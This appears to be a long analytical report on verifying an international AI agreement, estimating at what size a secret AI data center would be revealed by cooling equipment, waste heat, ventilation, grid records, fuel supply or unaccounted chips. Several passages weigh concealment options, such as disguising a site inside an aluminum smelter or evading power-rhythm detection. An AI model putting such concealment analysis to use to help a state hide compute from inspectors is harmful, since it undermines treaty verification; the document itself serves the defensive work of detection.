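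At 100 MW, a data center's cooling equipment no longer looks like an ordinary commercial building's, and it usually comes with other large equipment. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. The alleged 200 MW site would need about as much cooling as one building at Google's Omaha site, where seven cooling towers each have two fans 5.5 meters across.

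Construction makes a site of this size visible well before any cooling equipment arrives. Khazna, an Emirati company, planned a 100 MW data center in Ajman with a footprint of 100,000 square meters. Free satellite images with 10-meter pixels showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground on October 14, 2024, a day before the company announced that work had begun. Thirteen months later, the roof was still unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists puts cooling near the end of the building sequence, after the foundations, steel frame, roof and cladding. An analyst may therefore see a very large building going up for more than a year without being able to tell what it is.

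A gigawatt site would need about seven buildings like those at Abilene, which draw about 147 MW each, and every building would have long rows of chillers. Nobody would overlook the buildings. But Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and size alone does not show which kind a site is.

### The test behind the 10 MW threshold

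The main evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 MW is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which uses satellite images to judge whether a site is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW. Those four had capacities of 1.2, 0.5, 3.2 and 0.5 MW and included a small university cluster.

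The results fit the change in cooling equipment between 1 and 10 MW, but they don't locate the threshold precisely. The largest site the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample had nothing between that and 10 MW, so the results would look the same whether detection starts to work at 4 MW or at 10 MW. The sample also had only four sites below 10 MW, and the classifier missed all of them. If those sites were a random sample, the classifier could have a true detection rate as high as 53% below 10 MW and still miss all four 5% of the time.

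The perfect detection rate above 10 MW has a similar weakness, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. If it covers 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the same level of confidence, and if it covers 50, as high as 6%. Even 50 detections out of 50 would therefore not quite be enough for an agreement that tolerates a 5% chance of missing a site. The test also covered only sites whose owners had made no effort to hide them.

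Koopmanschap and Barten also do not give a false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centers. In a search of a whole country, this number could matter more than the detection rate. A classifier that examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms, while the 2023 estimate was at most about 1,300 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Someone would then have to check each flagged building by other means. Baker and colleagues therefore consider satellite and infrared images especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

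The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic about searching from scratch. It warns that even buildings at sites of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic for an analyst to identify without already knowing the location, and it describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. This is consistent with Clymer's result, because recognizing a data center in a picture of the right place is easier than finding the right place. An inspector checking an allegation that includes coordinates therefore has an easier task than one who must certify that a country has no undeclared sites.

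### Estimating power from cooling units

Once analysts have a location, they can estimate the site's power. Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and measures features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these features into cooling capacity. The next step is:

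**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lights, which puts cooling capacity between IT power and facility power.

The model puts the cooling capacity of the seven towers at Omaha at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion. At Epoch AI's default PUE of 1.2 for Google, this capacity implies between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

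Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. A site estimated at 200 MW from an image could therefore be anywhere from 100 to 400 MW. Actual errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as one calculated from the number of chips. But the group had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so this is not a fully independent test. For xAI's original Colossus, which has both towers and chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports an estimate of 200–500 MW, compared with an expected 300 MW.

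Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Checking against independent evidence helps catch such mistakes. For Abilene, the group compared estimates from six sources, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, before settling on 147 MW.

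Some large data centers have no obvious external cooling. Amazon's standard building has no visible fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which would draw tens of megawatts at close to 1 kW each. It is the clearest evidence that cooling does not always expose a site above 10 MW, and Amazon was not trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks of chips draw more power. It can recognize these buildings by their shape because Amazon has built many alike, but analysts would have nothing to compare with a design that a state built only once.

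Cooling equipment is also a better guide to power than to computing capacity, because an analyst can't see from above which chips a site holds. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will rise two-thirds, from 237 MW to 395 MW, by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity grows about 4.5 times.

### Why half of the world's AI computing is missing from the catalog

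Epoch AI launched its data center catalog in November 2025 with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The catalog then listed 13 large sites in the United States with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing.

The rapid increase in coverage is good evidence that the other 56% does not measure how much computing can stay hidden. Epoch added 73 sites within ten months because its researchers looked in more places and companies built more large sites.

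The group's search method also leaves large gaps, because even huge buildings in plain view can be missing from the catalog until someone has a reason to examine the area. The group usually starts with a company announcement, a news story, an existing database or a social media post before turning to satellite images. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. The researchers knew only that some were in Madison County, so they looked through images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. In New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

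Much of the remaining computing is in older and smaller data centers that the catalog mostly leaves out, or in countries that publish few permits. In other cases the owner is known, but not the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that most AI chips can be traced to their owners through public data, but those data may not show where the chips are.

So the missing 56% is almost no evidence of how much computing states have hidden. The 44% is equally weak evidence that searchers would find a hidden site, because nearly all of those owners filed permits, issued press releases or at least let others talk about the project. A better test would be to give analysts images of a whole region, without news or permits, and count how many of its known data centers they found at each size.

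### Waste heat seen from above

Photographs of cooling equipment show how much power a site could use, and infrared images can show whether it is running. If a 100 MW site covers four hectares, a square 200 meters on each side, it gives off 2,500 watts of heat per square meter, about two and a half times the strength of midday sunlight.

Thermal satellites can detect warm roofs and machinery, but they miss most of this heat because they mostly measure surface temperatures, and fans carry the heat away in the air. A surface would have to reach about 200°C to radiate 2,500 watts per square meter, and no data center has a roof that hot. To remove 100 MW with air that warms by 10°C, the fans have to move about 8,300 cubic meters every second. A breeze of 3 meters per second soon dilutes the warm air. Once it has mixed across the width of the site to a height of 50 meters, it is less than 3°C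 warmer than its surroundings, and once it has mixed to 500 meters, the difference is about 0.3°C.

Whether thermal satellites can pick out a site depends on the size of their pixels. The public satellite Landsat-8 has a thermal resolution of 100 meters, so a four-hectare site would fill only about four pixels. A 10 MW building of 2,000 square meters would fill a fifth of one pixel. If its roof were 10°C warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would read only 2°C warmer, which is less than the difference between a sunny parking lot and the field next to it.

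Commercial satellites can record much more detail. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British thermal-imaging company, released an image at 3.5-meter resolution of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. At that resolution, the four-hectare site would fill about 3,300 pixels and the 10 MW building about 160. The image shows heat from individual rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and shows which parts of the mine were running and which were idle. An inspector could use such an image to tell whether a suspicious building was in use, or whether a site that a state had declared closed was really shut down.

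The Rockdale image is still limited evidence about hidden sites. SatVu chose one of the largest data centers in the United States, whose location was already public, and did not report how much power the running parts drew or the smallest temperature difference its sensor can detect. Rockdale is a bitcoin mine, which turns electricity into heat in the same way as an AI data center, so the two would look similar from space.

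Repeated images could narrow the possibilities. Many buildings warm up by day and cool down at night, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips and cooling run constantly. Testing this requires images of the same site at different hours. SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and can take images by day and by night. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company says a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. That would make the test practical for a list of suspected sites, though steelworks and other plants that operate around the clock would also pass it.

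### Heat released into water

A site beside a river can release its heat into the water. Warming a cubic meter of water by 1°C takes about 4.18 million joules, so the calculation is:

**temperature rise in °C = heat in MW ÷ (4.18 × flow in cubic meters per second)**

Releasing 100 MW of heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second warms the water by about 0.24°C, and releasing 1 GW warms it by about 2.4°C. The alleged 200 MW site would warm it by 0.48°C. The river's flow matters as much as the site's heat output, because 100 MW would also cause a 2.4°C rise in a river with a tenth of the flow.

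Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, compared temperature changes of this kind with natural variation in sea surface temperature, which is about 0.3–0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. By that standard, 100 MW in the larger river would be hard to notice from a satellite and 1 GW would stand out. Many rivers with a flow of 100 cubic meters per second are also narrower than one Landsat-8 pixel, so the satellite's reading would mix the temperature of the water with that of the banks. A thermometer in the river would work better, but it would have to be installed on site.

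Satellites have tracked warm water from much larger sources, including a plume from the 5,900 MW Younggwang nuclear plant in South Korea that they followed for up to 100 kilometers. Nuclear plants typically release about twice as much heat as they generate electricity, so the plume may have carried around 12 GW, over a hundred times the heat of a 100 MW data center. The plant also released its water at the surface from a single point.

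Teague and colleagues conclude that a 150–200 MW cluster on the seabed is unlikely to be detected by its heat except in shallow, calm water. They calculate that 150 MW could warm the surface of a sheltered lake by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer does not mix with the water below.

No sensor that Teague and colleagues discuss combines HotSat-2's detail with accurate measurement of sea temperature. HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared light, with wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Satellites that measure sea temperature accurately compare two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the air, but their resolution is much coarser.

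Cooling towers remove most heat by evaporating water, so little of it reaches rivers. If evaporation removed all the heat, a 100 MW site would use about 41 liters of water a second, or 3,500 cubic meters a day. A site with towers therefore needs a large water supply, which an inspector may be able to trace even if the heat has dispersed.

### Underground sites

Putting a data center underground hides its building and much of its equipment from satellites. An analyst can no longer count rows of chillers or compare the cooling with the size of the building. The thresholds in Clymer's test do not apply either, because the test used images of visible sites.

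An underground data center would still have to carry its heat to the surface in air or water, because heat spreads through rock too slowly for the surrounding rock to absorb it for long. Over a 100-day training run, a 100 MW site would give off 8.6 × 10¹⁴ joules. If the tunnel walls were allowed to warm by 10°C, absorbing that much heat would take more than 10 square kilometers of granite wall.

If the site used air cooling, the 8,300 cubic meters of air per second calculated earlier would have to come out of the ground. At 10 meters per second, this would require about 830 square meters of outlets, plus a similar area of intakes. The outlets would cover less than a tenth of a Landsat-8 pixel but nearly 70 pixels at SatVu's resolution. If the site instead used water that warms by 10°C, it would need a flow of about 2.4 cubic meters per second, and the water would have to go to a river, a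 lake, the sea or cooling towers.

An analyst looking for an underground site therefore has to look for a ventilation outlet, which is much smaller than a large building. A 10 MW site would need about 83 square meters of openings, and large ordinary buildings, mines and road tunnels have ventilation too. A 1 GW site would need 8,300 square meters, more than a soccer field, with no obvious civilian purpose.

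Scher and Thiergart point out that intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction. Once a site is running, its fans and compressors vibrate, and seismic sensors may pick this up even where cameras show nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that such sensors have to be close to the suspected site and that damping the vibrations could prevent detection. They regard the sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, so an inspector would first need another lead, such as a warm outlet or an unexplained excavation, to know where to put them.

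## At what size the electricity supply reveals a site

A data center under a mountain needs as much electricity as one in an open field. Unless the site has its own power plant, a utility must supply that electricity, and the utility's records could give inspectors a lead when satellites don't. The usefulness of those records depends on the site's size relative to other users on the grid and on whether inspectors can get the records.

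### Connections from 10 to 1,000 MW

Larger customers need higher voltages. They use three-phase power, in which three wires share the load, and the current in each wire is:

**current = power ÷ (1.73 × voltage)**

At 20 kilovolts (kV), a common voltage for local lines, a 10 MW site needs about 290 amperes, which one heavy cable can carry. A 100 MW site would need ten times as much current, so engineers would connect it at a higher voltage. At 138 kV, it would need only about 420 amperes. According to RMI, an American energy nonprofit, customers above about 20 MW have to connect directly to the transmission system, the high-voltage network that carries electricity across a region.

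The 300 MW row in this table is based on Power Magazine's description of the connection for a 400 MW data center. The other voltages are common ones that keep the current manageable. The gas figures assume that on-site turbines supply all the power and turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

| Facility power | Normal connection | Gas for an on-site plant, per day | Who else would know of a grid connection |
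|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | One or two local lines at about 20 kV | 57,000 m³ | The local utility's planners, line crews and billing staff |
| 100 MW | Its own substation, at 110–138 kV | 570,000 m³ | Also the transmission company, the regional grid operator and the transformer supplier |
| 300 MW | Its own substation, with several 230 or 345 kV lines | 1.7 million m³ | Also the power plant operators who help meet the demand |
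| 1,000 MW | One or more large substations, at 345–500 kV | 5.7 million m³ | Also national grid planners, and perhaps the operators of neighboring grids |

Grid operators study how a large load will affect the system before they connect it, so people outside the project learn its location and planned size before the chips are running. Some governments require more. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) describes a Texas law that makes large users pay for grid upgrades, register their backup generators and allow remote disconnection in an emergency.

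A government could exempt its own hidden site from such rules, especially if it also owns the utility. The utility's engineers would still have to know about the load to supply it, so the government would have to trust them to keep quiet.

Connection requests can also mislead an inspector who manages to see them. The Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, reports in *Historical and Modern Large Loads* that utilities receive applications for many more projects than they expect developers to build. It also reports that many of the large loads now joining the grid are 500 MW to 1.5 GW at a single site. A request for a gigawatt is therefore no longer unusual in the United States, and the project may never be built.

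### Picking out a data center from load records

Analysts look for a load that is large and steady. Suppose an office park and a data center both peak at 10 MW. The office park draws 10 MW for ten hours each weekday and 3 MW the rest of the time, so it averages about 5 MW. The data center draws nearly as much at 3 a.m. on Sunday as at noon on Monday. A hidden site that only trains models should be steadier than a commercial one, because it has no customers whose demand falls at night.

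An analyst with hourly electricity records for every customer could sort the customers by size and by the ratio of night to daytime use. That would rule out most offices, shops and schools, but many other users would remain, with more of them at smaller sizes. The first three rows of this table draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Steady load | Other users with a similar pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations |
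| 1 MW | Cold stores, large hospitals and hotels, supermarkets, telephone exchanges |
| 10 MW | Paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, large hospital and university campuses |
| 100 MW | Bitcoin mines of average size, metal smelters, large chemical plants |
| 500 MW and above | The largest bitcoin mines and aluminum smelters |

Millions of customers in the United States alone draw power in the same range as a 0.1 MW site, so electricity records are useless for finding one. At 100 MW, there are few enough customers for an inspector to check each one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if the owner makes no effort to hide, monitoring power use works at 100,000 H100e and partly works at 1,000 to 10,000. If the owner does try to hide, they expect it to work only partly at 100,000 and to fail at the smaller sizes.

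Bitcoin mines are the hardest of these users to tell apart from AI sites, because they too are buildings full of chips that run day and night. They also provide a test of how well a government can find large computing sites in its own country. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, identified 137 mining sites. The agency knew the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW per site. The largest need up to 500 MW.

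The agency found these sites through trade publications, company reports, news articles, web searches and companies' replies to letters from members of Congress, not by searching load records. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites. A separate calculation from global bitcoin data put the electricity use of US mining at 25 to 91 million MWh a year, an average of 2.9 to 10.4 GW. The 7.5 GW difference would be enough to run 37 sites of 200 MW each.

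Few of those miners had much reason to hide, but the agency had not yet required them to report their electricity use. It planned a mandatory survey for 2024 and then discontinued it. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of the mines as an option for the federal government. The mines show how little governments routinely know, but a determined search with access to every utility's customer records would surely miss less.

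More detailed measurements could separate AI training from other steady loads. A data center's demand looks flat in hourly averages, but ESIG warns that it can change faster than grid operators have seen before. When thousands of chips train one model, they repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication, so their power use rises and falls together.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter and a statistical test for detecting this rhythm. Within a day, they detected most training runs hidden among declared work. The most successful evasion method left about one run in seven undetected after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

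That result is encouraging for inspections of known data centers. It is less useful for finding hidden ones, because utility meters typically record averages over 15 minutes or more, which would smooth out the rhythm. The researchers also looked for training among other AI work, whereas a power line shared with a steelworks could be much noisier.

### The same load on different national grids

An analyst without customer records can try to work from national totals, much as the CIA studied the grid in the Soviet Urals. The analyst estimates how much electricity the country generates, subtracts transmission losses and the expected use of homes, businesses and known factories, and considers what could account for the remainder. A hidden site stands out only if it uses more electricity than the error in this calculation.

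Epoch AI compared 30 GW of AI data centers with the electricity that several countries generated in 2024. Dividing its percentages by 30 gives the share for 1 GW. The last column of the table shows the smallest load an analyst could notice if the error were 2% of national generation, a figure assumed for illustration.

| Grid | Share taken by 200 MW | Share taken by 1 GW | Load equal to a 2% error |
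|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.017% | 0.083% | 24 GW |
| United States | 0.033% | 0.17% | 12 GW |
| Japan | 0.17% | 0.83% | 2.4 GW |
| France | 0.33% | 1.7% | 1.2 GW |
| United Kingdom | 0.6% | 3% | 670 MW |
| Hypothetical state averaging 2 GW | 10% | 50% | 40 MW |

Epoch AI's percentages are rounded. Using the EIA's figure of 450 GW for average US demand, a 1 GW site would use 0.22% of the country's electricity instead of 0.17%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

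The error may be larger than 2%. The EIA's range for bitcoin mining alone was 0.6% to 2.3% of US demand, and the US publishes detailed energy statistics. Growth in demand also makes a site harder to detect. If China's consumption rose by 5% in a year, that would add about 60 GW, or 1 GW every six days. No analyst could find a 1 GW site in China from national totals, let alone the alleged 200 MW site.

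The hypothetical small state uses about twice as much electricity as Seattle. A 200 MW site would raise the state's demand by a tenth, and a 1 GW site by half. The state would have to build power plants, import electricity from a neighbor whose grid operator could see the flow, or cut off other customers. Satellites can photograph new power plants, so outsiders might notice the increase even if the government published false statistics.

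Britain is an intermediate case. A 1 GW site would increase its electricity consumption by about 3%, which an analyst should notice if the published figures haven't been falsified, but the increase from a 200 MW site could be mistaken for the effect of a cold winter.

An unexplained rise in a country's electricity demand could mean a secret data center, or it could mean that the country's economic figures are wrong. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that economists have used mismatches between electricity consumption and reported economic growth to suggest that China exaggerated its growth. National totals also can't show where a site is.

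### Hiding a data center inside a factory complex

The best argument that a very large site could stay hidden comes from Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he doubted that outsiders would notice if China built the world's biggest AI data center. Among China's factories, he said, "a gigawatt is actually like a drop in the bucket." He suggested that China could stop making aluminum at a huge smelter, fill the site with AI chips and build other smelters to replace the lost production.

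In early 2025, Patel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*) that OpenAI's planned 2 GW Stargate project would be smaller than China's largest industrial sites. He was arguing that China could build such a data center quickly, not that it could keep one secret. Teague and colleagues also consider a site disguised as industry more likely than one on the seabed.

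Epoch AI reaches the opposite conclusion because of the cooling equipment, whereas Patel was mainly discussing electricity and construction. His plan works only if the complex has enough power available, the new cooling equipment doesn't stand out, nobody notices the missing aluminum, and the grid records don't expose the change.

**Spare capacity.** Industrial power connections can be reused. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that for two decades American data centers largely took over the power infrastructure of closed factories. SatVu took its thermal image in Rockdale, Texas, where, according to the EIA, two bitcoin mines occupy a former aluminum smelter and may each need up to 500 MW. Patel described a Texas bitcoin operation with a 300 MW gas plant whose owner was converting it to AI.

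These conversions were public, however, and the Rockdale smelter had closed. A working factory needs its power, and some of its apparent spare capacity is a reserve in case a line or transformer fails. If a 500 MW complex can spare 10% beyond that reserve, it has room for a 50 MW data center. To power a much larger one, the factory would have to cut production.

Patel, speaking from memory, said he thought the largest aluminum plant used more than 5 GW. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so a plant using 5 GW would produce roughly 3.1 million tonnes a year. An analyst should check whether any single site makes that much before assuming an aluminum plant could provide cover for a 5 GW data center.

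**Cooling.** A smelter already releases a great deal of heat, so replacing 200 MW of smelting with 200 MW of chips need not change the total. It would change the equipment, because smelting cells run at over 900°C and lose heat easily to the surrounding air, whereas chips need chillers or cooling towers. A complex that already has many cooling towers would provide better cover than a smelter. No published study seems to have tested whether analysts can spot a data center's cooling equipment in either setting, so this premise is the least certain of the four.

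Patel says other smelters could make up for the lost aluminum production. That would keep national output steady, but the converted site would still produce less. The table shows how much aluminum each hidden load would displace and how much of the host's power it would take.

| Hidden site | Aluminum lost per year | Share of a 500 MW complex | Share of a 1 GW complex | Share of a 5 GW complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
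| 50 MW | 31,000 tonnes | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 200 MW | 125,000 tonnes | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 500 MW | 313,000 tonnes | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 GW | 626,000 tonnes | — | 100% | 20% |

A country that made 40 million tonnes of aluminum a year would lose only 0.3% of its output to a 200 MW site. The change would be easier to see at the smelter. Each tonne of metal requires about two tonnes of alumina, the refined ore, so 250,000 fewer tonnes would arrive each year, or about 48 fewer 100-tonne railcars a week. A 5 GW complex could lose that many without attracting attention, but a 500 MW one would lose two-fifths of its deliveries. Thermal images might also show that a row of smelting cells had gone cold.

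The state could keep up the alumina deliveries for show, but the unneeded alumina would pile up or have to be shipped out again. It could also expand the complex instead of converting it, but that would bring back the new construction and extra power demand that the plan was meant to avoid. Replacement smelters elsewhere would also need electricity, so national demand would still rise by the hidden site's full power draw.

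**Access to grid data.** This premise is the easiest for the state to satisfy, because it could refuse to release its utilities' records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* still lists energy monitoring as something a rival can do alone, because spies might steal the data.

Stolen records might not help much anyway, because if chips replace smelting cells of equal power, the complex uses the same amount of electricity at the same steady rate. An inspector would learn more by comparing the smelter's electricity use with its shipments. If it uses enough power to make 500,000 tonnes a year but ships only 375,000, about 200 MW is unaccounted for.

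Patel's argument is persuasive for a 200 MW site in a multi-gigawatt complex, provided the cooling equipment blends in with its surroundings. It is much weaker for a 1 GW site, which would need the entire power supply of a 1 GW smelter or a fifth of the supply of the 5 GW one Patel recalled. Few countries have industrial sites on that scale, so the argument barely raises the limit for a small state.

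### Sites that generate their own power

A site with its own power plant has no utility bill and may not need a grid connection. Ordinary AI companies already generate power on site, so a gas plant beside a data center is no longer unusual. OpenAI's Abilene site started with on-site gas generation, and *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes turbines at the Colossus 2 site.

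Generating power on site removes the electricity record, but the site then needs fuel. A 100 MW plant that converts 40% of its fuel into electricity burns 250 MW of fuel. With diesel, that is about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker trucks of 30,000 liters each. A gas pipeline would avoid the trucks but add a supplier with its own records. All 250 MW eventually becomes heat, two and a half times as much as the data center would give off alone. Epoch AI calculates that exhaust from diesel generators for a gigawatt site could reach a US annual pollution threshold of 100 tons in a few hours.

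Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that a site could secretly use nuclear power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A reactor wouldn't need daily fuel deliveries, but it would add its own waste heat to that of the chips.

A data center can also draw electricity directly from an existing power plant. The EIA examined five small American plants that supplied bitcoin miners this way and found that the plants' combined output had risen sharply since 2021 and that a growing share of it was used on site. The agency had learned about the miners from press articles and company reports, so the output records confirmed what it already suspected. Without such a tip, an inspector would need a plant's fuel or output records to notice that an underused plant had suddenly become busy, and would then have to ask why.

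## How many chips and workers a hidden site could have

A disused power plant could supply 200 MW to a secret site, but the site would draw that much only if its owner had enough chips. AI chips are expensive and few companies make them, so outsiders can estimate how many exist. The number of chips they can't account for limits the combined power of all hidden sites, however well a state conceals each one.

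The alleged 200 MW site could power about 181,000 H100e at 0.85 kW of IT power each, or 385,000 at 0.4 kW each, which new hardware may reach around 2028. To fill the site, a state would have to collect a few hundred thousand H100e without other countries noticing.

### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of these to particular companies, 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million not attributed to particular companies, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat that million as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

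These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales through 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips would be lower because many newer chips count as more than one H100e.

The one million figure is a judgment, but there are reasons to think it is about right. Epoch AI says the other owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects and research laboratories. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100e. A researcher could probably identify many more of these owners with enough effort.

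Epoch AI estimates total sales from chipmakers' revenue and divides them among the largest buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and spending figures. Nobody has traced the 15.7 million chips by serial number. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia hasn't credited its largest customers with chips that smugglers took to China. The method gives a good picture of the market, but it wouldn't detect the disappearance of a few thousand chips from a large company's order.

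A state could also hide chips it had bought legally. Epoch AI doesn't break down the 1.12 million H100e in the Chinese category by company or say where they are. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, and foreign inspectors can't check Huawei's chips against an American company's sales. A cautious analyst should therefore start with all 4.5 million and reduce the figure only as evidence comes in.

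### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought in many anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two others, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

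The first estimate uses indictments and news investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100e.

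Epoch AI's median guess is that these cases represent 25% of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, but the method's median is 530,000 because Epoch AI also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The 25% guess is the weakest step in the calculation because it rests partly on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

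The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two medians are close, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI's total is also similar to the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e. However, both drew on the same 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, so their agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would.

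Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of those servers may not have held AI chips, but the gap makes an estimate in the hundreds of thousands more believable.

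More recent work suggests the number is still growing or was too low. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Only the smuggled chips matter for a hidden site in China, because the chips that Chinese companies rent remotely are in other countries.

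Smuggled chips are not necessarily in government hands. Many sellers move a few dozen chips a month, and one told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A government that wanted 181,000 H100e in one building would have to buy or seize them from many owners or, more plausibly, take over a few of the largest smuggling operations. About half of the 80,000 chips in the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme were Nvidia's newer B200s. If all 80,000 had gone to one site, they would have drawn about 142 MW of IT power, or 185 MW for the whole facility, which is nearly enough hardware for the secret 200 MW site.

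### Chips a state could divert before an agreement

Past smuggling shows what China could obtain while evading export controls, but an agreement would bring new monitoring and a new reason to cheat. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a detailed scenario by a research group called the AI Futures Project, considers this situation. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

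The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and runs the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e if the deal started then.

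The group gives two other figures for the size of a covert project. Its median estimate of what such a project could have is 1.5 million H100e, while one branch of the scenario assumes 500,000. These are 0.75% and 0.25% of a world stock of 200 million, so both are inside the range. The median is an estimate of how much China could collect, before any allowance for the chance that someone later discovers the project. The writers chose 500,000 for one version of the story, so the difference of a million H100e is not an estimate of what inspectors would find.

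Members of the AI Futures Project also think other countries would very likely detect a covert project of 500,000 H100e. They are more confident that better verification technology would rule out such a project by 2040. They had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and still consider their estimates very uncertain.

The 0.1–1.4% range also depends heavily on tracking chips better than anyone does now. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is already about 3% of the world's stock, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million is about 5%. If 3% of 200 million H100e were missing in 2029, a state could have 6 million to hide, four times the Plan A median.

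### The three estimates in megawatts

Multiplying each stock by the IT power per H100e gives the combined IT power of all the hidden sites that stock could fill. Facility power would be about 30% higher.

| Stock of chips | H100e | IT power at 0.4 kW | IT power at 0.85 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips not traced to a particular company | 4.5 million | 1,800 MW | 3,825 MW |
| Unaccounted for, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | about 1 million | 400 MW | 850 MW |
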